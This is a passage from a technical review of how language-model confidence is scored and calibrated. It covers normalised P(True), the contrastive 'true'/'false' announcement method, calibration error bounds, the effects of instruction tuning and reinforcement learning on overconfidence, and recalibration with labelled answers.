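Evaluators turn the token probabilities into a score in different ways. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.06 and "False" 0.02, and the other 0.92 goes to replies that open differently. The raw score of 0.06 looks like a firm rejection, although the model favours "True" by three to one. The normalised version considers only the two words:

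$$P_{\text{norm}}=\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True})+P(\text{False})}$$

This gives 0.75. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, also adds up the probabilities of each word's variants, such as capitalised forms and forms with a leading space, because tokenizers treat them as separate tokens. Even then, the first token may not be the answer. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) points out that some models begin with formatting marks, and reasoning models begin with a special token that opens their thinking. One version of its method therefore searches the reply for a token containing "true" or "false".

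Phalod compared P(True) with log-likelihood on five small open-weight models. Each model was given the question and the options, and the option with the highest average log-likelihood per token counted as its answer. The table shows how well three confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. The figures for the sum are based on the options that the sum ranked first, so they don't always cover the same answers as the other figures.

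| Model | ARC Challenge, average | ARC Challenge, sum | ARC Challenge, P(True) | TruthfulQA, average | TruthfulQA, sum | TruthfulQA, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
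| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

On the science questions of ARC Challenge, P(True) was clearly the best score for three of the models. On TruthfulQA, the summed log-likelihood beat P(True) for all five models. TinyLlama's P(True) was usually higher for its wrong answers than for its right ones. One possible reason is that a model that assigns a high probability to a popular falsehood also tends to label it true, so asking the model whether it is true adds little. Phalod suggests something similar, but the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this explanation.

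DeepSeek-R1-Distill learned to reason before answering, but this test did not let it. It got only 28% of the ARC questions right, close to guessing, so its low scores may reflect the test more than the model's ability to check itself.

Other tests have given equally mixed results. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models answering questions about tables of data. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) got 0.779 for Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions and 0.648 on a second set of questions. Even on the trivia questions, the Brier score was 0.314, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. Rescaling the scores using 500 answers already marked right or wrong lowered it to 0.189.

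Many models say "True" too readily. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), many models gave scientific answers a P(True) near 1 whether or not they were correct. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) describes a tendency to affirm any answer shown, and corrects for it by asking about wrong alternatives too. For an answer $a$ and alternatives $d_1,\dots,d_K$, the corrected score is

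$$\frac{\exp(P_{\text{True}}(a)/\tau)}{\exp(P_{\text{True}}(a)/\tau)+\sum_{k}\exp(P_{\text{True}}(d_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant set for each model that determines how much small differences count. If Canberra gets 0.95 and Sydney 0.90, both look almost certain. With $\tau=0.05$, the corrected score is 0.73 for Canberra and 0.27 for Sydney. The correction works by bringing back the comparison between rival answers that the true-or-false question had removed.

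### The same claim after two announcements

In October 2026, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, turned the question round. P(True) puts the claim in the prompt and measures the probability of a verdict. They put the verdict in the prompt and measure the probability of the claim. The model processes the claim once after "The following statement is factually true:" and once after the same words with "false". The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the contrastive factual evidence:

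$$\hat E(y)=\log q(y\mid\text{true})-\log q(y\mid\text{false})$$

Here $y$ is the claim and $q$ is the probability that the model gives it. The claim is identical in both runs, so a rare name or an awkward phrase lowers both log-likelihoods and largely drops out of the difference. Suppose "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a log-likelihood of −17.0 after the first announcement and −18.5 after the second. A longer and more surprising claim, that Venus takes longer to rotate once than to orbit the Sun, might have −48.0 and −49.5. The evidence is 1.5 for both claims, although the model gives the one about Venus a far lower probability.

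The contrast keeps the entire sentence the same and changes the text before it, whereas minimal pairs in grammar keep the message the same and change its form. The contrast also resembles the PMI correction, except that a text announcing a falsehood replaces the neutral text.

Bayes' rule explains why this difference should indicate truth. Let $T$ mean that a claim is true and $F$ that it is false. Then

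$$P(T\mid y)=\frac{P(y\mid T)\,P(T)}{P(y\mid T)\,P(T)+P(y\mid F)\,P(F)}$$

Dividing this by the same expression for $F$ gives the odds that the claim is true, and the shared denominator disappears. In logarithms,

$$\log\frac{P(T\mid y)}{P(F\mid y)}=\log\frac{P(y\mid T)}{P(y\mid F)}+\log\frac{P(T)}{P(F)}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the claim itself. The second, the prior log-odds, depends only on how common true claims are in the collection the claim comes from. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, converts log-odds $t$ into a probability. If half the claims are true, the prior term is zero, and evidence of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.82. Srey and colleagues call this probability the contrastive factual posterior.

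The derivation needs $P(y\mid T)$, the probability of drawing this claim from the true ones. The model gives only the probability of the claim after a sentence that announces a truth. This substitute works only if the announcement makes true claims more probable relative to false ones. There is some reason to expect this. In a set of news articles, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that two events mentioned in the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. If falsehoods cluster in this way, a model predicts text better by tracking whether the current text is reliable, and the announcement could serve as a sign that it is. But the announcement may also change the probabilities of claims because of their topic or style, regardless of whether they are true.

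### Why shared errors cancel

Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the error in the claim's log-likelihood after the "true" announcement, compared with the value that Bayes' rule requires, and let $\varepsilon_0$ be the error after the "false" announcement. The error in the evidence is $\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0$. If an unfamiliar village name makes the claim's log-likelihood 3.0 too low after one announcement and 2.8 too low after the other, both log-likelihoods are badly wrong, but the evidence is off by only 0.2.

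Srey and colleagues derive an upper limit on the calibration error from this. Suppose both errors have the same mean and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their correlation is $\rho$, and the evaluator knows the share of true claims. The variance of the difference is then

$$\text{Var}(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)=\sigma^2+\sigma^2-2\rho\sigma^2=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The sigmoid function is never steeper than 1/4, so an error in the log-odds causes an error at most a quarter as large in the probability. Averaging over claims with the same stated probability can only make the errors smaller, since some are too high and others too low. The calibration error (CE), here the root mean square gap between confidence and the share of true claims, therefore satisfies

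$$\text{CE}\le\frac14\sqrt{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}=\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

For $\sigma=1$, the limit is 0.35 if the errors are uncorrelated, 0.11 if their correlation is 0.9, and zero if they are perfectly correlated.

A strong correlation is plausible, because the same model scores the same words twice. But nobody can measure the correlation directly, because the ideal probabilities are unknown, and the limit on calibration error is useful only if $\sigma$ is small or the correlation is extremely high. For the log-likelihood of a long sentence, $\sigma$ could easily be 5. A correlation of 0.9 would then allow a calibration error of up to 0.56, and lowering that limit to 0.11 would require a correlation of about 0.996.

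Srey and colleagues also depart from the derivation in their default score, which divides the difference in log-likelihoods by the number of tokens. Bayes' rule requires the summed log-likelihoods, and they describe their score as an approximation. If the Canberra claim has 7 tokens, the division reduces the evidence from 1.5 to 0.21 and the probability from 0.82 to 0.55.

### True and false claims in eight languages

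For the main test, Srey and colleagues used 48,680 short statements about animals, chemical elements, cities, companies, inventions and scientific facts, with 6,085 in each of eight languages. Half of the statements are true in the original setting. The collection comes from *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, by Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025). They had GPT-4o translate an existing English set and linguists check the result. Xiao and colleagues list Indonesian where Srey and colleagues list Hindi, so it isn't clear who translated or checked the Hindi statements.

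The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of 12 open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC for some of the scores, averaged over models.

| Score | English | Spanish | Hindi | Thai | Mean of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the bare statement | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.560 | 0.584 | 0.644 |
| P(True), raw | 0.618 | 0.602 | 0.543 | 0.558 | 0.591 |
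| P(True), normalised | 0.744 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.628 | 0.694 |
| Contrast | 0.778 | 0.731 | 0.581 | 0.601 | 0.689 |

The contrast and normalised P(True) both did better than plain likelihood. They were practically tied on average, since the gap of 0.005 is smaller than the reported standard error of about 0.014. The contrast was ahead in English but behind in Hindi and Thai, where no score worked well. Raw P(True) did worse than plain likelihood, which shows how important it is to take "False" into account.

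The difference between the log-likelihoods after the "true" and "false" announcements had a mean AUROC of 0.689, higher than either log-likelihood alone. The log-likelihood after "true" had 0.631, no better than perplexity without any announcement, and the one after "false" had 0.603.

Both methods scored lower on instruction-tuned models than on base models, but P(True) fell further. On base models with plain text, normalised P(True) had an AUROC of 0.782 and the contrast 0.736. On instruction-tuned models given the prompt in their usual chat format, P(True) had 0.550 and the contrast 0.652. P(True) is therefore the better choice for a base model, and the contrast is better when an evaluator must use the chat format. An older paper found the opposite effect of further training on P(True). *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) tested eight Falcon and Mistral models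 on statements such as "Victor Hugo was born in China". Its version of P(True), the probability of "Yes", worked better on instruction-tuned models than on base models. That study used different models and prompts and didn't normalise against "No", so the effect of further training may depend on any of these.

The statements are translations of the same claims, so the poor results in Hindi don't mean that the models lacked the facts. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.879 with the contrast in English but only 0.570 in Hindi. Srey and colleagues trained small additions to the model so that the difference between the two log-likelihoods in Hindi matched the difference in English. This raised the Hindi AUROC to 0.705 on statements not used for training, without using labels for which Hindi statements were true. Making both log-likelihoods match their English values,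 instead of only the difference, left the Hindi AUROC at 0.571.

### Scores close to one half

The contrast had the lowest mean expected calibration error of the ten scores tested, 0.115, compared with 0.206 for normalised P(True). But its error was lowest in the languages where it was least informative, Hindi (0.060) and Thai (0.064), and highest in English (0.158).

For example, suppose half of 100 claims are true, and a score gives 50 of the 100 a probability of 0.51 and the others 0.49. If the score is useless, about half the claims in each group are true, and the calibration error is only 0.01. Now suppose that 80% of the claims at 0.51 are true and 20% of those at 0.49. The AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the calibration error also rises, to 0.29, because the probabilities are much too close to 0.5. The Brier score improves only slightly, falling from 0.250 to 0.244.

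The contrast's Brier scores were 0.248 in Hindi and 0.246 in Thai, almost the same as for a constant prediction of 0.5, and 0.231 in English. Srey and colleagues conclude that the low calibration error in Hindi and Thai partly reflects the compression of probabilities towards 0.5. Dividing the evidence by length probably contributes, since evidence closer to zero gives a probability closer to 0.5. They applied the sigmoid only to the length-normalised evidence, so their results don't show how well calibrated the probability from the full sum would be.

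The contrast's average lead over the other scores is also less solid than it looks. Maximum sequence probability had a lower calibration error than the contrast in six of the eight languages, although its mean AUROC was only 0.567. Scores such as perplexity aren't probabilities, so Srey and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 before measuring calibration. Perplexity's calibration error of 0.477 depends heavily on that rescaling, because a few extremely high values can push nearly all the others to one end of the scale.

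### The share of true claims

The prior term matters when true and false claims are not equally common. If only one in ten claims is true, the prior log-odds are log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, and a claim with evidence of 1.5 has a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.82. The claim still looks better than most of the others, but it is more likely false than true.

Srey and colleagues tested this by varying the share of false claims from 10% to 90%. When they still assumed equal shares of true and false claims, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to about 0.4 at the extremes. When they used the correct share, it was as low as 0.04. The AUROC didn't change, because the prior adds the same number to every claim's log-odds.

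Scores close to one half would produce almost exactly these figures. If nine out of ten claims are true and every score is near 0.5, the gap is about 0.4. When the evaluator enters the correct share of true claims, all the scores move to about 0.9 and the gap nearly vanishes. The figure of 0.04 therefore shows that the evaluator supplied the right average, but the scores may still barely separate true claims from false ones.

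The share of true claims in a collection from the internet or a chatbot's replies is usually unknown, and estimating it requires checking a sample. In a multiple-choice question where exactly one of four statements is true, the share is one quarter. An evaluator who only wants to rank the four statements doesn't need this prior, since it can't change their order. Srey and colleagues tested individual claims, so we don't yet know how well the contrast would rank rival answers to the same question.

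P(True) doesn't require such a number, but it has the same problem. Assigning too high a probability to "True" in effect builds in the assumption that most claims are true, and the evaluator can't set that assumption directly.

### The wording of the prompts

The choice of words affects both methods. Phalod tested two P(True) prompts, one of which presented the task as an audit of the answer. On ARC Challenge, the AUROC differed by at most 0.026 between the two. On TruthfulQA, P(True) with Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.620 with the audit prompt and 0.548 with the other, while the average log-likelihood scored 0.611, so the wording determined which method did better.

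For the contrast, Srey and colleagues wrote five pairs of announcements and averaged the evidence over them. One pair, for example, says that the statement "agrees with the facts" or "conflicts with the facts". Averaging raised the mean AUROC from 0.673 with the first pair alone to 0.689, but it required ten runs of the model per claim instead of two. They don't report the other four pairs separately, so it is unclear how much an unlucky choice of a single pair could lower the score.

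The language of the prompt had a similarly small effect. For statements in languages other than English, the contrast had an AUROC of 0.733 on base models when the announcements were in the same language as the statement, and 0.715 when they were in English. Normalised P(True) scored lower with prompts in the statement's language, at 0.763 compared with 0.781 for English prompts.

Wording can also keep errors from cancelling. A negated sentence may be more likely after "conflicts with the facts" than after "agrees with the facts", whether or not it is true, and subtracting the two log-likelihoods doesn't remove that bias. If an announcement raises the log-likelihood of every claim by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but all the probabilities shift as if the evaluator had assumed the wrong share of true claims. Averaging over several pairs of announcements reduces the effect of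 any one pair's quirks. It can't remove a bias they share, and all five English pairs contain the word "facts", "factual" or "factually".

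## When the scores are calibrated

Such a bias can make the confidences wrong without changing the ranking. The choice between summing and averaging the token log-probabilities can do the same, as with the Canberra and Sydney sentences, and the effect grows with the length of the statements. If two statements of ten tokens each have log-likelihoods of −20 and −21, a softmax over the totals gives the first a confidence of 73%, while a softmax over the per-token averages gives it 52.5%.

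Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant $t$ before the softmax, and a larger $t$ brings the confidences closer together. Averaging over ten tokens has the same effect here as setting $t = 10$, while $t = 2$ would give the first statement 62%. Only a test on questions with known answers can show which of these confidences matches the model's accuracy.

### Confidence in a ranked statement

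Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested whether statement ranking is calibrated. They used 7,731 facts from the database Wikidata, such as where a person died, and put each candidate answer for a fact into the same sentence. They passed the summed log-likelihoods of the resulting statements through a softmax and took the largest value as the model's confidence. They tested 21 models that predict the next token and eight masked models, an older type that fills gaps in a text. Most of the models were overconfident, especially the masked ones.

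The table gives the calibration error of five next-token models under three definitions of confidence. The error is a version of ECE in which every bin holds the same number of answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Softmax | Margin | Five phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 15.6% | 0.299 | 0.153 | 0.116 |
| OPT 6.7B | 42.8% | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 7B | 62.4% | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
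| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.2% | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Gemma 3 12B (instruction-tuned) | 53.9% | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.053 |

The margin is the top confidence minus the runner-up's, so confidences of 73% and 27% give a margin of 46%. For the last column, Kissling and colleagues worded each statement in five ways, added up the final answer's confidences from the wordings where it ranked first, and divided by five. If it ranks first in three of the five wordings, with a confidence of 0.8 each time, the result is 0.48.

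The margin always lowers the confidence, and the five-phrasing score lowers it whenever the wordings disagree. That helps overconfident models, but it would make a well-calibrated model underconfident. The last column is also based partly on different answers, because when the wordings disagreed, Kissling and colleagues took the answer from the wording with the lowest confidence.

They also found that averaging over tokens instead of summing lowered the calibration error but made the answers much less accurate. With the average over the whole statement, OPT 1.3B never had a confidence above 0.5. Low confidences match the accuracy of a model that is usually wrong, so its calibration error can be low simply because averaging flattens the confidences. For the more accurate models, the same flattening made the confidences too low.

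Calibration also depends on the number of candidates. Some of the facts came with 60 possible answers, and cutting the list to a handful considerably raised the calibration error of the smallest next-token models. With five candidates, GPT-2 Large was right 49% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.33. Confidence scores that are well calibrated with 60 candidates may therefore be poorly calibrated on an exam with four options per question.

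### Why predicting text can produce calibration

Some of these models came close to calibration even though they had no training in judging their own answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that starts from a base model's training loss, the average negative log-probability of the text that actually comes next.

Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its favourite answer 70% of the probability, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Now scale the favourite down to 60% and everything else up from 30% to 40%. The loss rises by log(0.7/0.6) when the favourite is right and falls by log(0.4/0.3) when it is wrong. On average it changes by

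$$0.6\log\frac{0.7}{0.6}-0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.3}=0.092-0.115=-0.023$$

The adjustment lowers the loss. If training has already found all the simple adjustments that lower the loss, this kind of miscalibration can't remain.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove one part of this argument, that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that training finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn, with only partial proofs to support this. Because the model writes one token at a time, making "Paris" a less likely answer means changing the probabilities of the first token, which requires some estimate of which answer the reply will give. They show that a model with such estimates needs only a small extra computation to make the adjustment.

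The theory concerns the meaning of an answer, not its exact wording. A model might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Let $B(x,z)$ be a rule that assigns each reply $z$ to a question $x$ to a group with the same meaning. The probability of group $k$ is then

$$P(k\mid x)=\sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k}P(z\mid x)$$

Nobody can list every possible reply, so Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50, group them by meaning with a text-matching program or another language model, and count the replies in each group. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the confidence in Paris is 0.7.

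Unlike the likelihood of a single sentence, this quantity adds up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer, so surface form competition doesn't lower it. The rival answers are also the ones the model might have given, while statement ranking uses a list that the evaluator wrote. A model can be well calibrated over its sampled answers and still be overconfident when a softmax compares five listed sentences, so Kissling and colleagues' results don't contradict the theory.

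### Short answers and long reasoning

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated if they can predict, before generating any text, how likely they are to arrive at each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments with four families of models, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two datasets contained mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two contained factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The researchers prompted the models to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning.

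Base models that gave short or one-sentence answers were well calibrated in nearly every experiment. This was true even of models with fewer than a billion parameters, although they got far fewer questions right. A small model can be wrong most of the time and still be calibrated if its sampled answers disagree with each other often enough.

With reasoning, the same base models became underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the replies. If 25 of 50 replies give the right answer and the rest give various wrong ones, the confidence is 0.5, even though the most common answer is correct. The theory allows for this, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

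To test that explanation more directly, they trained a small addition to each of several Qwen2.5 base models to predict the spread of the model's answers from the question alone. Models with more accurate predictions tended to be better calibrated. This correlation supports the explanation, though it comes from one family of models and one dataset.

Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect models to be calibrated on tests such as TruthfulQA, because their argument covers only questions that resemble the training text. If most people repeat a falsehood, a model can't lower its loss by making the falsehood less likely than it is in their writing, so the model's confidence matches what people write rather than what is true.

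### What further training does to confidence

Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated in the same experiments, mostly by being overconfident. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 had already shown that the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions was clearly worse after further training than before it.

A small calculation shows why training on rewards could have this effect. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and a model can't tell which case it is in. It picks A with probability $q$. The prediction loss is lowest at $q=0.6$. But if the model earns one point for every correct answer, its expected reward is

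$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

which is highest at $q=1$. Reward training thus pushes the model to choose A every time, even though A is wrong in 40% of cases.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes this argument for reinforcement learning in general and extends it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO rewards widening the gap between the two answers, whether or not the resulting probabilities match any real frequency. Supervised fine-tuning trains on example answers with the same loss as the original training, so it should do less harm to calibration.

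Models released at several stages of their training mostly fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found the base and supervised versions better calibrated than the one also trained with DPO. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Tulu 3 8B, an openly documented model, through supervised tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The share of replies it classed as confident errors grew over these stages to 3.83%, 13.7 times the base model's share.

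*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found, however, that supervised tuning can significantly worsen calibration on exam questions in several languages. The paper suggests this happens because the tuning examples differ too much from the test questions. Nakkiran and colleagues predict calibration only on questions like those in the training data, so this result limits how widely their theory applies in practice but doesn't refute it.

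The chat format may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that an instruction-tuned model is more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own than when the user supplies it. P(True) for the same answer could therefore depend on who appears to have given it.

Poorly calibrated probabilities can still be useful. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. They asked each model for the letter of its answer and used the probability of that letter as the confidence. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated, but their confidences better separated right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC was 0.52 for Falcon 7B, close to guessing, and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo.

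These models are old now, but Xie and colleagues found much the same combination in five newer ones. They divided each option's probability by the total for all valid options, or used a normalised yes-or-no version of P(True) when no options were listed. Average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, while average calibration error ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. GLM-4 9B was well calibrated on three of the four tests with listed options, so further training doesn't always ruin calibration.

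### When the prompt states the odds

One can also test a model's confidence without knowing which answer is right, by using a prompt that determines the correct probabilities. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) describes a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and measures the probability that models give to each colour being drawn. Red should get about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

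All 12 tuned models tested were poorly calibrated. On the marble problems, a simple rule that always gives 70% to the more common colour came closer to the right odds than any of them. The models' preferences also depended on irrelevant details. GPT-4o-mini often chose whichever colour came first in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B often chose the second.

Tuning did help the models put far more of their probability on the colours in the bag. For Gemma 2 27B, the share rose from 54% to almost 100%. But tuning also concentrated that probability too heavily on one colour, so a softmax over the two colours would turn a difference of one marble into near certainty. Lovering and colleagues had told the tuned models to match their outputs to the numbers. Without that instruction, a model that has learned to give the single best answer might reasonably say "red" every time.

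### Confidence after reasoning

Reasoning models pose a further difficulty because the probability of the final answer depends on everything the model has written before it. If a calculation ends with "so the total is 42", the model will almost certainly answer "42", whether or not the calculation is correct. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) showed an extreme case with models that process both images and text. When these models reasoned and answered repeatedly in one conversation, the log-probability of the answer rose almost to zero after the first round, meaning a probability close to 1.

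Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured calibration on mathematics problems. They compared the average probability of the final answer's tokens with the average for all tokens in the reply.

| Model and test | Share of wrong answers | Calibration error, answer only | Calibration error, whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.053 |
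| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GSM-Hard | 0.650 | 0.622 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3 8B Thinking, GSM8K | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3 8B Thinking, GSM-Hard | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.144 |

For the Qwen model, the calibration error for the answer tokens equals the share of wrong answers, as happens when the confidence is practically 1 every time. The error is low on GSM8K (0.042) only because the model rarely makes mistakes there. Scoring the whole reply worked better because replies that end in a wrong answer have somewhat lower token probabilities, and these small differences add up over many tokens.

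Other measurements suggest that the calibration of reasoning models differs by developer. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* examined the probabilities that base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models assigned to answer letters. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single letter for each question, though Mistral's did not. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also concentrated their probability on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread theirs more widely, and their calibration was about as good as that of base models or better. They tended to weigh several options in their reasoning, while gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one early. It is unclear from the paper whether this causes the difference, because the developers haven't disclosed how they trained the models.

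The good result for Qwen3 and the table above come from different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. One test measured the probability of a letter in a multiple-choice exam, and the other measured the probability of the digits at the end of a calculation. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a reasoning model calibrated in one format is also calibrated in the other.

The same paper found that agreement among ten sampled answers tracked accuracy well, even after long reasoning. This appears to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that reasoning broke calibration. Part of the conflict may come from how each measured calibration. The paper summarised its results with the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even for a model whose accuracy was always 20 points above its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues measured the size of the gap between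 confidence and accuracy. But the paper also describes its calibration plots as well aligned, so some disagreement remains.

How a model is trained to reason affects where in its reply its confidence is useful. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways on the same mixture of mathematics problems. They measured confidence by how strongly the model's predictions concentrated on a few tokens. Before reasoning, the confidence of the version trained with reinforcement learning had an average AUROC of only 0.32 for predicting which problems it would solve, so it tended to be more confident about the ones it would fail.

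After the reasoning, the version trained with reinforcement learning had the most useful confidence of the three. When Li and colleagues let only the most confident 10% of its finished replies vote on the answer, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy by about 5 points for the other two versions, which had learned from a stronger model, one from its written solutions and the other from its token probabilities. These results depend only on the order of the confidences, so they don't show whether the confidences are calibrated. They do show that reinforcement learning can leave useful information in the probabilities even when it makes them too high.

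### Recalibration with known answers

If the order is informative but the numbers are wrong, an evaluator with some known answers can correct the numbers. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two constants to a score $z$:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\alpha z+\beta))}$$

The constant $\alpha$ stretches or shrinks the differences between scores, and $\beta$ shifts every score by the same amount. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=-1$, the confidence for a score of 4 drops from 98% to 73%. As long as $\alpha$ is positive, the order stays the same. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises, so it can correct some ranges of confidence more than others.

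Calibration can take surprisingly few labels. Ma, Schell and colleagues got large improvements from 50 labelled answers. The harder test needed fewer labels than the easier ones, because a small sample of easy problems contains hardly any confident mistakes to learn from. Plaut and colleagues needed only 20 labelled answers to choose a cut-off below which a model should decline to answer. When wrong answers were penalised, using the cut-off substantially improved the models' test scores. A cut-off is easier to fit than a full set of confidences because it uses only their order.

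Terven and colleagues fitted the two constants that rescale Qwen3-14B's P(True) on 500 labelled answers from TriviaQA, then applied the same constants to new questions. They released an answer only if its recalibrated confidence was above a threshold. At a threshold of 65%, fewer than 35% of the released answers should be wrong. On 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, 23.0% of the released answers were wrong, but on 500 questions from Natural Questions, another collection of short factual questions, 63.2% were.

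The rescaling still greatly improved the confidences on Natural Questions, lowering the Brier score from 0.544 to 0.237. But an evaluator who relied on the stated 65% would have been badly misled. Some of the errors may be the grader's, because Terven and colleagues marked answers by exact matching with a list. A person who reviewed 150 replies with help from ChatGPT found that 40 the program had marked wrong were correct. The researchers had chosen these replies to cover different kinds of cases, so this isn't an overall error rate, but it shows that the labels used for recalibration can be wrong.

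When Terven and colleagues increased the number of labelled answers used to fit the old score to 8,000, its Brier score on TriviaQA stayed at 0.189. Fitting two constants can correct a score's scale without adding information about which answers are right. Training a separate scorer on the same 8,000 answers worked better, raising the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852 and, after recalibration, lowering the Brier score to 0.154. Even the trained scorer released too many wrong answers on Natural Questions, 45.7% at the 65% threshold.

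Ma, Schell and colleagues found the same problem with transfer when they fitted isotonic regression on one model or test and used it on another. The table shows how this changed the calibration error of the answer-token confidence, where negative numbers are improvements. The models are Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Instruct.

| Fitted on | Used on | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|
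| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSM-Hard | −0.209 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 |
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | Llama, GSM-Hard | −0.527 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 |

A correction fitted on hard problems lowers the confidences too much for easy ones. The last row is probably more extreme because Qwen's answer confidences were almost all close to 1. A score slightly below that level suggested an error for Qwen but could be normal for Llama.

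Recalibration can give a score a low calibration error even if the score doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. For Qwen3 8B Thinking on GSM-Hard, isotonic regression reduced the calibration error of the answer-token confidence from 0.190 to 0.034. Replacing every confidence with 0.81, the model's overall accuracy, would do about as well, so an evaluator should check the AUROC before recalibrating.

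Xie and colleagues used known answers to change the model itself. They gave Qwen3-4B supervised training after its reinforcement learning, partly on its own correct solutions to change its style as little as possible. Average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on unfamiliar questions.

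All these corrections require some labeled answers, and statement ranking is attractive partly because it doesn't need any. A few hundred labels are easy to get for trivia or school mathematics. For questions that nobody has answered yet, the labels have to come from other questions, and the evaluator must assume that a given score corresponds to the same accuracy on both sets. That assumption failed between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, although both consist of short factual questions in English.

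## Ranking a model's own answers and training on the ranking

A score that poorly predicts how often an answer is right can still help researchers choose between answers. They can have the model answer the same question many times and keep the answer with the best score, instead of scoring statements written by an evaluator. Some also train the model to give high-scoring answers on the first try. Neither method needs an answer key, but both depend on the score ranking right answers above wrong ones for the same question.

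### Right answers that a model rarely gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how well several scores do this. For a question $q$ with a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $W$ of wrong ones, they define a model's knowledge under a score $S$ as the share of correct-wrong pairs that the score ranks correctly:

$$K=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\right]$$

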